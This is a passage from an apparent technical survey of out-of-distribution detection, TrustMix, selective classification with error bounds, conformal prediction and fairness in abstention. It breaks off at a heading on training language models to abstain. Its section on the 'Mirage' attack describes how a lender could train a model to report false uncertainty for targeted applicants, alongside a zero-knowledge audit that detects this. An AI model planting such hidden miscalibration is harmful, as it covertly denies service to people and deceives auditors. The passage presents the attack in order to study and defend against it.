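Suppose a network distinguishes cats from dogs with two features, which also serve as its two logits. Training cats average (10, 2) and training dogs (2, 10), and each feature varies independently with a variance of 4. A photograph of an aeroplane happens to produce (5, 1). Its scores are

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(5-1)}} = 0.98, \qquad E = -\log(e^5 + e^1) = -5.0, \qquad D = \frac{(5-10)^2 + (1-2)^2}{4} = 6.5$$

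The table compares it with three other photographs.

| Photograph | Features | Softmax probability | Energy | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical cat | (10, 2) | 1.00 | −10.0 | 0 |
| A cat and a dog together | (9, 8) | 0.73 | −9.3 | 9.25 |
| Aeroplane | (5, 1) | 0.98 | −5.0 | 6.5 |
| Typical cat with its features multiplied by four | (40, 8) | 1.00 | −40.0 | 234 |

The most suspicious photograph is different for each score. The softmax probability is lowest for the picture of both animals, where the network may well give the wrong label. Energy is highest for the aeroplane, whose class is not on the list. The Mahalanobis distance is by far the largest for the enlarged cat, which is extremely unusual but correctly classified. Scaling up that cat's features further would push the softmax probability closer to 1, as in the ReLU theorem, and would also lower the energy, so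 the cat would look more and more familiar by both scores.

Real scores don't match the three targets this neatly, but the example shows why the best score depends on the target.

### Missing familiar features

In the example, energy picks out the aeroplane because it has few of the features the network learned to detect. Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, propose that detectors based on logits generally work this way. They studied the maximum logit, which behaves much like energy. A trained network has many units that respond to patterns useful for recognising the listed classes, such as fur or ears. A new kind of object activates fewer of these units, so the evidence for every class shrinks and the largest logit falls. The detector can therefore flag a new object without any unit responding to its unfamiliar features, such as the aeroplane's wings.

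Dietterich and Guyer examined the features directly. In a network trained on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, images of those classes raised about ten features above a chosen level of activity, while images of the other four classes raised only about six. In another experiment, they blurred the main object in each photograph to find out which features depended on it. Across 857 images of unlisted objects, nearly all the variation in the novelty score came from features that normally count towards a class when present.

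The hypothesis predicts that a partly hidden object will look unfamiliar. If a sofa hides half of the typical cat and halves both its features, they become (5, 1), the same as for the aeroplane. No score calculated from those features can distinguish the two. Dietterich and Guyer tested the prediction by heavily blurring the objects in images of listed classes. The maximum logit's AUROC for separating listed from unlisted objects fell from 0.67 to 0.54, close to chance. A warning from such a detector therefore doesn't show whether the object is partly hidden or unfamiliar, although the two need different remedies.

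A network treats an unfamiliar object as familiar if the object has enough familiar parts. A robot dog with ears, a muzzle and four legs could activate most of the dog features, and its metal joints would have no effect if no unit responded to them. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this the "familiarity trap", in which a network confidently mistakes new categories for similar known ones. Dietterich and Guyer add that a network can miss a new object next to a familiar one, because the familiar object alone produces a high logit. By the same reasoning, a chest X-ray that shows both ordinary pneumonia and a kind of tumour outside the network's known classes would look routine.

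Later work generally supports the hypothesis. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) reports that detectors relying only on familiar features consistently miss anomalies made of new ones. *All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) reports that foreign images were easier to detect when cropped, which breaks up whole objects, than when resized, which leaves them intact.

It is less clear whether the network never registers the new features or registers them and then discards them. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *COSTARR*, argue in part for the second possibility. A feature may respond strongly to an unfamiliar object but barely affect the predicted class's logit because its weight for that class is near zero. Their detector uses the features both before and after this weighting, and they report that it clearly outperforms earlier methods. If they are right, some evidence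 of novelty reaches the last layer, but a score based only on the logits loses it.

Training on more classes also helps. Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on ten classes of everyday images, then added 80 more classes to the training. The AUROC for detecting ten new classes rose from 0.757 to 0.886, even though the score still used only the original ten logits. New objects still activated fewer features than familiar ones, so the score seems to have still relied on detecting familiarity, which the extra classes improved.

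### The best score depends on the network

Dietterich and Guyer also predicted that the maximum logit would beat the Mahalanobis distance, since the distance gives weight to features irrelevant to the predicted class. The maximum logit did better on all five of their datasets, for example by 0.88 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. But according to *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025), later researchers fixed much of the distance's poor performance on large image collections by normalising the features first. The distance's poor results may therefore partly reflect how the features were scaled, which makes them weaker support for the hypothesis than they seem.

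Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared many scores for detecting unfamiliar inputs on convolutional networks and vision transformers, using three training methods and four image datasets. They used CLIP to measure how far the unfamiliar images were from the training data, then sorted them into near, middle and far groups. They treated scores as tied if their results did not differ significantly.

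Simple probability-based scores were best at catching ordinary mistakes across network types, but the best scores for detecting unfamiliar images depended on the network. In convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between classes worked best on unfamiliar images that were similar to the training data, and scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive on less similar ones. In fine-tuned vision transformers, the leading scores mostly measured how much of an input's features could not be reconstructed from the main patterns in the training features.

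The researchers traced part of this to neural collapse, the tendency of a trained network to gather the features of each class tightly around one point. Scores that measure the distance to a class average or a class boundary did better when collapse was strong. The researchers used eight measurements of collapse to predict a shortlist of good scores for a network, without using any unfamiliar images. They fitted the predictor on one convolutional design and tested it on another. Compared with always using the best single score, the shortlist cut the average shortfall from the ideal choice by 55–80%.

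The improvement is probably smaller in practice, because the test scored each shortlist by its best member, and a developer with no unfamiliar images would not know which member that was.

Which of two simple scores ranks higher can depend on the performance measure. *GHOST* (2025) tested one large image network on four collections of unfamiliar images. The maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 0.75–0.87, ahead of the maximum logit (0.71–0.82) and energy (0.68–0.77). In Dietterich and Guyer's results, by contrast, the maximum logit was slightly ahead on every dataset. But when *GHOST* set each threshold to accept 95% of familiar images, the maximum logit accepted slightly fewer unfamiliar images than the softmax probability did on all four collections. A hospital will use a single threshold, so the error rates at that threshold matter more to it than an average over all thresholds.

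### What theory rules out

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) proved in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that no detector can guarantee better results than chance without an assumption about which unfamiliar inputs it will meet. Intuitively, a score reduces a whole image to one number, so many images share each value. Someone who knows how the score is computed can therefore assemble a collection of unfamiliar images whose scores have the same distribution as those of the training images, and the detector will separate the two sets no better than chance (an AUROC of 0.5).

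Such a collection may never occur in practice, so theorists have studied what is possible under narrower conditions. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) use probably approximately correct (PAC) learning theory, which concerns whether a method with enough examples will, with high probability, get close to the best possible result. They found a condition that any learnable detection problem must satisfy and proved that detection is impossible to learn in several settings. They also note that some of the assumptions behind these proofs may not hold in practice.

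Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider such negative results about whether OOD detection can be learned too pessimistic. Uniform learnability requires a single number of training examples to be enough for every case under consideration. Non-uniform learnability lets that number vary from case to case, and several of the negative results become positive under this weaker requirement. However, a developer who can't tell which case applies may also be unable to tell whether the training set is large enough.

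### The wrong-question argument

Li and colleagues argue that choosing a better score would not fix the basic flaw in these detectors, which is that they don't measure whether an input came from a different distribution. Distance in feature space measures how much the input's features differ from those of the training data, while a softmax probability estimates which listed label is right. Training a network only to separate the listed classes does not require it to learn to recognize inputs from a different distribution.

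They demonstrated this with a network trained to classify aeroplanes, cats and trucks. It did this well, but its features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with its features for cats, because nothing in its training required it to separate the two. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance.

The softmax probability can be low for familiar inputs and high for unfamiliar ones. Many ordinary ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so the network is unsure which label to give even though the photograph is familiar. Scores based on logits separated such photographs from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Across 14 networks, thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted, on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar ones.

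To estimate how well any detector could do, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, although a real detector would have no unfamiliar images to train on. Even with the largest network they tested, the classifier fell more than five percentage points short of a perfect AUROC on the hardest images. A curved boundary or the activity of earlier layers might separate images that a straight boundary in the last layer does not, so their description of this gap as irreducible is too strong. Real detectors did worse than the classifier, mainly because they had no way to select the right features. Choosing the best features for each collection of unfamiliar images raised the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC by more than ten points on average, but features chosen for one collection made detection worse on others.

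The usual remedies did not fix the problem either:

- **More networks.** Disagreement shrinks as familiar data accumulate, so with unlimited data an ensemble would agree on everything although unfamiliar inputs would still exist. Li and colleagues showed the effect by training only a single linear layer. Large networks can fit the same data in many ways, so their disagreement away from the data may last longer.
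- **An extra class.** A network that had cups and skyscrapers as its examples of "other" recognised bottles and cans as "other", but not hamsters and mice, which looked more like one of its listed classes, porcupines.
- **Training for low confidence on unrelated images.** This improved the detection of most new classes but lowered accuracy by more than ten points on altered images of the listed ones.
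- **Modelling the data directly.** A model of how probable each input is does not show how probable it would be under some other source, and Li and colleagues found that a more accurate model of the training data could be a worse detector.

The loss of accuracy on altered images reflects a conflict between two goals. Developers want a network to read scans from a new hospital correctly, which requires ignoring differences between scanners, but a detector of unusual inputs has to notice those differences. Li and colleagues acknowledge that many users would rather have a network that handles such changes well than one that flags them.

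Their argument is strongest against detectors meant to catch inputs from unlisted classes, and weaker against those meant to catch wrong answers. For example, they report that a language model trained to classify whether one sentence follows from another accepted over 95% of the examples from SNLI, a different dataset, as familiar. SNLI has the same task and the same three labels. If the model gets those examples right, accepting them is the correct decision, even though they come from another distribution.

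*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026), the one direct reply, describes itself as complementary. It found that a test of detection on similar-looking classes had included a class from the training set among its "unfamiliar" images, so detectors were marked wrong for rating that class as familiar. Correcting the mistake raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. Some apparent failures of detectors are therefore failures of the test, but correcting the test would not help a detector flag the dogs that the network could not tell from cats.

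### TrustMix

A detector's score also leaves open what the system should predict once it stops trusting the model. TrustMix, the method by Ziomek and colleagues, requires the developer to answer that separately. It combines the model's prediction $p_f$ with a fallback $p_0$:

$$p(y \mid x) = T(x)\, p_f(y \mid x) + \big(1 - T(x)\big)\, p_0(y \mid x), \qquad T(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{g(D(x))}}$$

The trust $T$ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how unusual the input is, which is normally measured by a Mahalanobis distance $D$ averaged over several layers. The function $g$ is a small network whose weights are all positive, so its output can't fall as $D$ grows. The model itself stays unchanged. For classifiers, TrustMix mixes the logits, because mixing the probabilities worked less well.

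Suppose a network estimates from a noisy photograph that a person is 90 years old, with a standard deviation of 3 years. The fallback is an average of 35 with a standard deviation of 20, and the trust is 0.2. The combined estimate is

$$0.2 \times 90 + 0.8 \times 35 = 46$$

and its variance is

$$0.2 \times 3^2 + 0.8 \times 20^2 + 0.2 \times 0.8 \times (90-35)^2 \approx 806$$

or a standard deviation of about 28 years. The last term comes from the gap between the two predictions, so TrustMix becomes less certain when the model strongly contradicts the fallback.

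Developers fit the gate on familiar data that the model did not see in training. Some of those examples are more unusual than others, which lets the gate learn how quickly the model's predictions get worse with distance from the training data. When Ziomek and colleagues removed the most unusual examples, performance on shifted data usually dropped much more than when they removed the same number at random.

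TrustMix guarantees that the trust, which is the weight on the model, never rises as the distance grows and that it approaches zero as the distance grows without limit. It does not guarantee that the combined prediction is accurate, or that an input the model gets wrong will have a large distance.

The table shows two of the tests where the model predicts a number. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability density the model gave to the true value, so lower is better. Coverage is how often the true value fell inside an interval that should contain it 95% of the time.

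| Shifted data | Measure | Model alone | With TrustMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted photographs of faces | Penalty | 8.36 | 1.57 |
| Corrupted photographs of faces | Coverage | 60% | 83% |
| Weather at new places and times | Penalty | 1.64 | 0.24 |
| Weather at new places and times | Coverage | 89% | 85% |

TrustMix greatly reduced the penalty in both tests, but on the weather data its intervals missed the true value more often than the model's own intervals did. Ziomek and colleagues treat coverage as secondary because they fitted every method to reduce the penalty. Coverage might matter more to someone who relies on the interval to include the worst plausible storm.

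For classifiers, the main benefit was calibration. On heavily corrupted CIFAR-100 images, TrustMix lowered one network's expected calibration error from 0.29 to 0.19. But it raised the error of ResNet-152, an ImageNet classifier, from 0.040 to 0.069. Ziomek and colleagues report both ResNet-152 figures, yet state that TrustMix had the lowest error on corrupted images, or statistically tied for the lowest, with every network. They tested classifiers only on corrupted images of listed classes, so the results don't show how TrustMix handles images of unlisted classes.

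The gate's success depends on the distance rising when the model fails. In tests, the rank correlation between distance and error ranged from 0.08 for predictions of a ship's engine power to 0.49 for the face photographs. If a network gives dogs almost the same features as cats, the gate may assign the model almost as much trust on dogs. Distances from earlier layers might help. A developer can replace the distance with another score, but energy would be a poor choice for very large inputs. The enlarged cat in the earlier example has an energy of −40, far below that of any normal cat, so the gate would assign the model at least as much trust there as on familiar photographs.

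TrustMix depends just as much on the fallback. The default fallback uses the average and spread of the model's own predictions on the training data. In an artificial test where the true values became less variable away from the training data, the penalty was 0.71 with this default, 0.66 with a fallback that used the correct spread, and 11.29 for the model alone. So a rough fallback can be far better than none, but Ziomek and colleagues warn that a badly chosen one can make predictions worse.

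Like the constant guess, a fallback that reproduces the class frequencies in the training data can label every sufficiently strange scan healthy. But TrustMix lets a hospital choose a more cautious fallback. If the system answers "healthy" only when the predicted chance of disease is below 2%, setting the fallback's chance of disease at 10% will send those strange scans to a doctor.

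## Abstaining with a bound on the error rate

TrustMix reduces a model's influence as inputs become stranger, but it doesn't limit how often the system is wrong. A hospital may want at most 2% of the diagnoses a system gives to be wrong, for example. Chow's rule can't guarantee such a limit if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. Another approach is to set a maximum error rate in advance and let the system abstain as often as it must to stay within it.

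### Coverage and selective risk

A selective classifier is a predictor $f$ combined with a rule $g$ for when to answer. The system answers if $g(x) = 1$ and abstains if $g(x) = 0$. Its coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and its selective risk is its error rate on those:

$$\text{coverage} = E[g(x)], \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{E[\ell(f(x), y)\, g(x)]}{E[g(x)]}$$

Here $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The rule usually compares a confidence score with a threshold. A risk–coverage curve shows how the selective risk changes as the threshold falls and the system answers more often.

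The table does this for ten predictions, ranked by confidence. The model gets the eighth and tenth wrong. The last column shows what happens if its most confident answer is also wrong.

| Answers given | Confidence of the last one added | Last one added | Selective risk | Selective risk if the top answer is also wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | Right | 0% | 100% |
| 2 | 0.97 | Right | 0% | 50% |
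| 3 | 0.95 | Right | 0% | 33% |
| 4 | 0.92 | Right | 0% | 25% |
| 5 | 0.88 | Right | 0% | 20% |
| 6 | 0.83 | Right | 0% | 17% |
| 7 | 0.76 | Right | 0% | 14% |
| 8 | 0.68 | Wrong | 13% | 25% |
| 9 | 0.60 | Right | 11% | 22% |
| 10 | 0.52 | Wrong | 20% | 30% |

The system could answer seven of the ten inputs without a mistake if it weren't for the confident error. That error raises the risk at every level of coverage and keeps it from falling below 14%. Raising the threshold beyond that point increases the risk again, because the system drops every correct answer before it drops the confident error. In a sample of thousands, one such error would barely change the risk, but a whole class of inputs that produces them, such as foggy images, would raise it in the same way.

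Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare real accuracy-coverage curves with a perfect ordering, which accepts every right answer before any wrong one. With that ordering, a model with 80% accuracy could answer 80% of its inputs without error. Real systems can't always achieve this, even with the best possible score. If half of a set of identical half-erased digits were originally 8s and the rest were 3s, any rule has to accept or refuse them all, right and wrong answers alike.

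### Choosing the threshold

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) starts with a trained network and a separate calibration set of $m$ labelled examples. Its procedure has five steps.

1. Choose a target error rate, such as 2%, and a small probability $\delta$ that the final bound is wrong, such as 0.1%.
2. Rank the calibration examples by confidence.
3. Set the threshold at the middle of the ranking. Count the $n$ examples that the system would answer and the $k$ that it would get wrong.
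4. Find the highest true error rate $b$ that is still compatible with so few errors, by solving

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j}\, b^j (1-b)^{n-j} = \frac{\delta}{\lceil \log_2 m \rceil}$$

5. If $b$ is below the target, try a lower threshold, which gives more answers. Otherwise try a higher one. Halve the remaining range each time, and after $\lceil \log_2 m \rceil$ rounds report the last threshold and its bound.

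The left side of the equation is the chance of seeing $k$ errors or fewer if the true error rate were $b$. The right side is $\delta$ divided by the number of rounds, because each threshold has its own chance of showing a low error rate by luck.

The bound requires a lot of labelled data. With 5,000 calibration examples there are 13 rounds. At $\delta = 0.001$, the system must answer 469 examples without an error to certify an error rate of 2%. Even a model that makes no errors would need to answer about 9,500 examples to certify 0.1%, nearly twice as many as the calibration set contains.

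Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the procedure on three image collections, using the highest softmax probability as the confidence score and $\delta = 0.001$. In every test, the error rate on new images stayed below the reported bound. The table shows how much the procedure reduced coverage.

| Images | Coverage at a 2% target | Coverage at a 5% target |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.7% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 21.3% | 44.5% |
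| ImageNet (ResNet-50) | 25.9% | 48.8% |

The proof assumes nothing about the quality of the confidence score. A poor score reduces coverage, but the reported bound still holds. If no threshold meets the target, the reported bound can exceed it, as in the last column of the ten-prediction table, so a developer has to compare the two.

The proof does need the test inputs to come from the same distribution as the calibration examples. The equation treats each answered calibration example as an independent draw with the same chance of error as a future answered input. Suppose a system makes errors on 1% of its answers during calibration and has a certified bound of 2%. A new scanner then supplies 5% of the scans it answers, and it gets half of those wrong. Its error rate becomes

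$$0.95 \times 1\% + 0.05 \times 50\% = 3.45\%$$

The certificate still gives 2%, because nobody has repeated the calculation.

The fallback can also break this assumption. If farmers respond to a refusal by sending new photographs until the system accepts one, wrong answers that get a high confidence score by chance will be more common among the accepted photographs than they were in the calibration set.

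Rabanser and Papernot tested selective classifiers on artificially corrupted photographs and on tissue slides from a different hospital. As the shift grew, accuracy at a given coverage fell further below what it would have been if the classifiers had abstained on their mistakes first. The classifiers made more mistakes and also became worse at choosing which inputs to abstain on.

### Learning when to abstain

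The 2017 procedure adds abstention to a network that learned to answer everything. Around 2019, researchers began to build abstention into the training itself.

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, compare this to a student who knows that she will have to answer only five of ten exam questions, and so studies the five easiest topics. SelectiveNet has one output that predicts the class and another that decides whether to answer. Training minimises the selective risk plus a penalty for falling short of a target coverage $c$:

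$$\text{selective risk} + \lambda \max(0,\; c - \text{coverage})^2$$

A third output has to make a prediction for every training example, and developers discard it after training. Without it, the network would concentrate on an easy subset of the data before it had learned useful features. The drawback is that each target coverage requires its own network.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Gamblers*, instead add an "abstain" class and treat the network as a gambler who can hold back part of the stake. If the network puts $p_y$ on the right class and $p_0$ on abstaining, its loss is

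$$-\log(o\, p_y + p_0)$$

where $o$ is the payoff for a winning bet and the network gets back whatever it withheld. With ten classes and a payoff of 2, a network that is 90% sure of its answer does best to bet 80% and hold back 20%. At 60% it should bet 20%, and at 50% or below it should bet nothing.

In this example, the best amount to hold back depends only on the highest class probability, so ranking inputs by either one gives the same order. Liu and colleagues accept that one can calculate the best rejection score from the probabilities without training, and they attribute their method's advantage to the features the network learns.

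The table shows the error rates both papers reported on CIFAR-10. These rates are of historical interest, since all three methods used a network design from 2014.

| Coverage | Softmax threshold | SelectiveNet | Deep Gamblers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.79% | 6.79% | 6.12% |
| 90% | 2.89% | 2.43% | 2.19% |
| 80% | 1.05% | 0.86% | 0.66% |
| 70% | 0.42% | 0.32% | 0.43% |

Deep Gamblers had fewer errors even when it answered everything, so part of its lead at 90% and 80% comes from being a better classifier.

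Climate scientists have a different reason to let a network abstain during training. Some states of the atmosphere and ocean are much more predictable than others. In *IDK*, a blog post, Elizabeth Barnes argues that a network required to answer every time probably wastes effort on samples that nobody could predict. Barnes and Barnes (2021), in *Controlled abstention neural networks for identifying skillful predictions for classification problems*, use the loss

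$$-\log(p_y + p_0) - \alpha \log(1 - p_0)$$

The first term is small if the network is right or abstains, and the second penalises abstention. A controller adjusts $\alpha$ during training until the network abstains on the user's chosen share of samples.

They tested this on artificial maps of sea surface temperature, which the networks sorted into ten classes. At the same coverage, the abstaining networks were up to 4.5 percentage points more accurate than the best ordinary network with a threshold. In a test modelled on El Niño, only maps with a strong warm signal had fully reliable labels. Both kinds of network gave answers for about the same share of the reliable maps, but the abstaining networks were more accurate on them. In another test, where two of the ten classes had random labels, the abstaining networks were also better at selecting which maps to classify.

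### Whether learned rules beat a threshold

Later comparisons suggest that most of the benefit of methods that learn when to abstain comes from better predictions. Feng and colleagues found in 2023 that these methods could owe their gains to a stronger classifier rather than to better decisions about when to abstain. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) describes this finding and reports the same pattern in language models.

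In *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024) ran the broadest test, with 18 methods on 44 datasets of images and tables. They found no clear winner, and most methods did not differ significantly. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that simple probability scores were best at catching ordinary mistakes on a set of networks that included some trained with the Deep Gamblers loss.

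Rabanser and Papernot tried several ways to improve the confidence scores of networks trained on CIFAR-100. Temperature scaling made the networks better calibrated but hardly changed how close they came to the perfect ordering. With more than two classes, it can change how inputs rank by confidence, but usually only a little. Averaging five independently trained networks helped most because it reordered the predictions, but it requires training and running all five.

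*Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) recounts a 2016 theoretical argument for learning the abstention rule, which is that a threshold on confidence is generally not the best possible rule. A network with a fixed design may give the same confidence to inputs that differ greatly in how often it gets them wrong, and a separate rule could distinguish them. So far, no learned rule has done this reliably across datasets. For a developer who already has a trained network, a softmax threshold with a calibration set is a sensible starting point.

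### Sets of possible answers

Conformal prediction replaces the choice between one answer and none with a set of possible answers. A common version starts with $n$ labelled calibration examples and gives each the score $1 - p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model assigned to the true class. The developer picks an acceptable miss rate $\alpha$ and takes the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$-th smallest score as the cut-off $q$. For a new input, the set contains every class with

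$$1 - p_k \leq q$$

With 99 calibration examples and a miss rate of 10%, $q$ is the 90th smallest score. If $q$ is 0.8, a class needs a probability of at least 0.2 to enter the set. A scan with probabilities of 0.66 for pneumonia, 0.24 for a collapsed lung and 0.10 for "normal" then gets the set {pneumonia, collapsed lung}. A doctor can act on this set because it narrows the choice to two conditions and excludes "normal", which is a reason not to send the patient home.

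The guarantee holds because, if the new example is of the same kind as the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The score therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the true class. This argument works for any model, however badly calibrated, but a poor model produces larger sets.

"Of the same kind" means exchangeable: every ordering of the old and new examples must be equally likely. This condition is slightly weaker than independence, but it fails if a new scanner is introduced, a disease becomes more common over time, an attacker picks the inputs, or a fault blacks out the lower third of scans only after calibration. If the model makes confident errors on the blacked-out scans, their sets will each contain only one diagnosis, a wrong one, and will look like the most certain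 results.

The 90% is also an average over all inputs. Suppose 600 of 1,000 patients get a set with one diagnosis and the other 400 get a set with every diagnosis on the list. The large sets always contain the right diagnosis, so all 100 permitted misses can fall among the 600, an error rate of nearly 17%. A clinic that acts on the single diagnoses and refers everyone else is using the system as a selective classifier, and the 10% limit doesn't apply to the diagnoses it acts on. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) cites later conformal methods, by Angelopoulos and colleagues, that use the calibration set to control the accuracy of the accepted answers directly.

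### Guarantees for arbitrary inputs

Some theorists do not assume that test inputs resemble the training data. They have to assume something else instead, because Zhang and colleagues proved that no detector can beat chance on every kind of unfamiliar input.

Goldwasser and colleagues (2020) study a learner that receives labelled training examples and a batch of unlabelled test inputs, which an attacker may have chosen. They assume that one rule from a known family labels both sets correctly. The learner picks a rule $h$ that fits the training examples, then looks for another rule in the family that agrees with $h$ on those examples but disagrees on many of the test inputs. It refuses to label the inputs where the two disagree, and repeats the search on the remaining inputs until no such rule disagrees with $h$ on more than a small share of the batch. The correct rule also fits the training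 examples, so the remaining inputs that $h$ mislabels make up at most that share of the batch.

The program that told sparrows from pigeons by weight shows how this works. Suppose the heaviest sparrow in the training data weighs 35 grams and the lightest pigeon 250 grams, and the family consists of all rules with a single dividing weight. Rules that divide anywhere between 35 and 250 grams fit the data but disagree about birds in that range, so the learner refuses to classify those birds if the batch contains many of them. Every rule that fits the data labels the 100-kilogram ostrich a pigeon, so the learner wrongly does the same. No rule in the family labels an ostrich correctly, so this error doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers unfamiliar inputs only if they belong to the listed classes.

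Goldwasser and colleagues bound both the error rate on the test batch and the share of familiar inputs that the learner refuses. Both bounds shrink roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $n$ is the number of examples and $d$, the VC dimension, is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. For the dividing weights, $d$ is 1. For a neural network, $d$ is typically at least as large as the number of weights, so the bounds aren't useful for a network with more weights than training examples. They also don't limit how many unfamiliar inputs the learner refuses, and searching for a disagreeing rule can be too slow even for simple families.

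In 2023, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan reduced the computation by judging the test batch as a whole. Their method, testable learning with distribution shift, runs a statistical check on the unlabelled test inputs. If the batch passes, the classifier's error rate is guaranteed to be low on inputs from that source. A batch from the training distribution must pass with high probability. They gave efficient algorithms for simple families of classifiers, such as those that divide the inputs with a flat boundary, provided the training inputs follow a convenient distribution such as a Gaussian. Real images don't follow such distributions, so a hospital can't apply these results directly to its scans. The check can also reject an entire batch because of a slight shift, although in 2024 Goel and colleagues found efficient methods that tolerate small shifts for some families.

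A system in use usually receives its inputs one at a time. In *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, Yu and Blanchard (2026) study a stream in which an adversary may replace any number of ordinary inputs with inputs of its choice. The learner is penalized for each wrong answer and for each abstention on an ordinary input, but not for abstaining on a replaced one. As in the 2020 work, they assume that one rule from a family with a finite $d$ labels everything correctly. Earlier researchers solved this problem for a learner given the distribution of ordinary inputs in advance, but a real system seldom has that information.

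Yu and Blanchard's algorithm doesn't need to know the distribution. Over $T$ inputs, for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1/3, it keeps errors and expected false abstentions within a constant factor of

$$\text{errors: } T^{3\alpha}, \qquad \text{false abstentions: } d^2 \log^{5/3}(T)\; T^{1-\alpha}$$

At $\alpha = 1/4$, both grow as $T^{3/4}$, ignoring the logarithm, so their share of the stream shrinks towards zero as the stream gets longer. But the stream has to be extremely long. With a million inputs and $d = 1$, and ignoring the unknown constant, the limit on false abstentions is about 2.5 million, more than the number of inputs.

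They also prove that no algorithm can avoid the trade-off. For some families with $d = 1$, an adversary can force any learner to make at least $T^\alpha/32$ errors or $T^{1-\alpha}/2$ false abstentions on average. With a million inputs and $\alpha = 1/2$, that means about 31 errors or 500 false abstentions.

The algorithm also receives the true label after each input. Yu and Blanchard have a version that receives the label only when it answers, but a hospital may not learn the correct diagnosis for months. Their main result assumes that the adversary fixes its inputs in advance. If the adversary reacts to the learner's answers, their guarantees cover only families with extra structure, such as linear classifiers, and they leave the general case open.

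### Unequal error rates

A low selective risk can hide a high error rate for a minority. Jones and colleagues showed in 2020, on five datasets of images and text, that abstention can widen the accuracy gap between groups, and even lower accuracy for some groups, while improving accuracy overall. This happens mainly when a model relies on a shortcut that works for most people, such as treating a medical device visible in an X-ray as a sign of disease. In a group where the shortcut fails, the model may be wrong more often when it is confident, so a confidence threshold removes the answers that were more often right.

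The table gives an invented example with 1,000 patients. The system refuses a fifth of each group.

| | Majority | Minority | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Error rate if it answers everyone | 5% | 30% | 7.5% |
| Patients refused | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Errors avoided | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Error rate on the rest | 1.3% | 32.5% | 4.4% |

Abstention cuts the overall error rate by about two-fifths but raises it for the minority. A certified 5% bound on the overall error rate could be valid here even if nearly a third of the answers for the minority were wrong.

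This is a serious objection to a single threshold, but developers can respond in two ways. They can first train the system to be similarly accurate across groups. Jones and colleagues found that abstention then improved accuracy in every group. Developers can also calibrate a separate threshold for each group. At a 2% target and $\delta = 0.001$, this requires several hundred labelled examples per group that the system answers correctly, and a group with many confident errors may get almost no answers. Its members would be safer from wrong diagnoses but would wait longer for a doctor. Both remedies require developers to know which groups to check.

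### Uncertainty as a pretext

An institution can also use abstention as a pretext for turning people away. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical lender that wants to avoid certain applicants. Rejecting them openly could attract a regulator's attention, so the lender labels them "uncertain" and sends them into a review so slow or demanding that many give up.

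The researchers showed that a lender could build this into the model. Their attack trains the network normally on most applicants, but on the targeted ones it pulls the probabilities towards

$$\varepsilon + \frac{1-\varepsilon}{C} \text{ for the true class}, \qquad \frac{1-\varepsilon}{C} \text{ for each other class}$$

where $C$ is the number of classes. With two classes, "repays" and "defaults", and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, these are 0.55 and 0.45. The model still favours the right class, so a check of its accuracy finds nothing wrong, but any reasonable threshold will refuse the applicant. (They call the attack Mirage, but it has nothing to do with answers about missing images.)

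The proposed defence looks for confidence that is too low. If the model is right about 90% of the targeted applicants but reports 55% confidence, an auditor with suitable test data can see the gap. The lender may not want to reveal its model, so the audit uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing the information behind it. The lender proves that the deployed model produced the confidence scores and that its calibration error on the auditor's data is below a public limit. Rabanser and colleagues report that this defence detected the manipulation in their experiments.

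The audit works only if the auditor's data includes enough of the targeted people. If they make up 1% of the data, a gap of 35 percentage points adds only 0.0035 to an average calibration error, which is easy to miss. An auditor who suspects discrimination against a particular group should therefore test that group separately.

A well-calibrated model can still treat people unfairly. If a lender has never collected much data on an immigrant community, its model may be right about only 55% of those applicants and report 55% confidence. It would pass a calibration audit but abstain on nearly all of them. A calibration test doesn't show why the lender lacks the data or what happens to people after the model abstains, so the auditor would have to investigate both.

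## Training language models to abstain

Selective classifiers withhold an answer when a score falls below a threshold. A language model can also write "I don't know", so developers can try to train it to do this at the right times. But ordinary training and testing push it towards guessing.

### Why guessing pays

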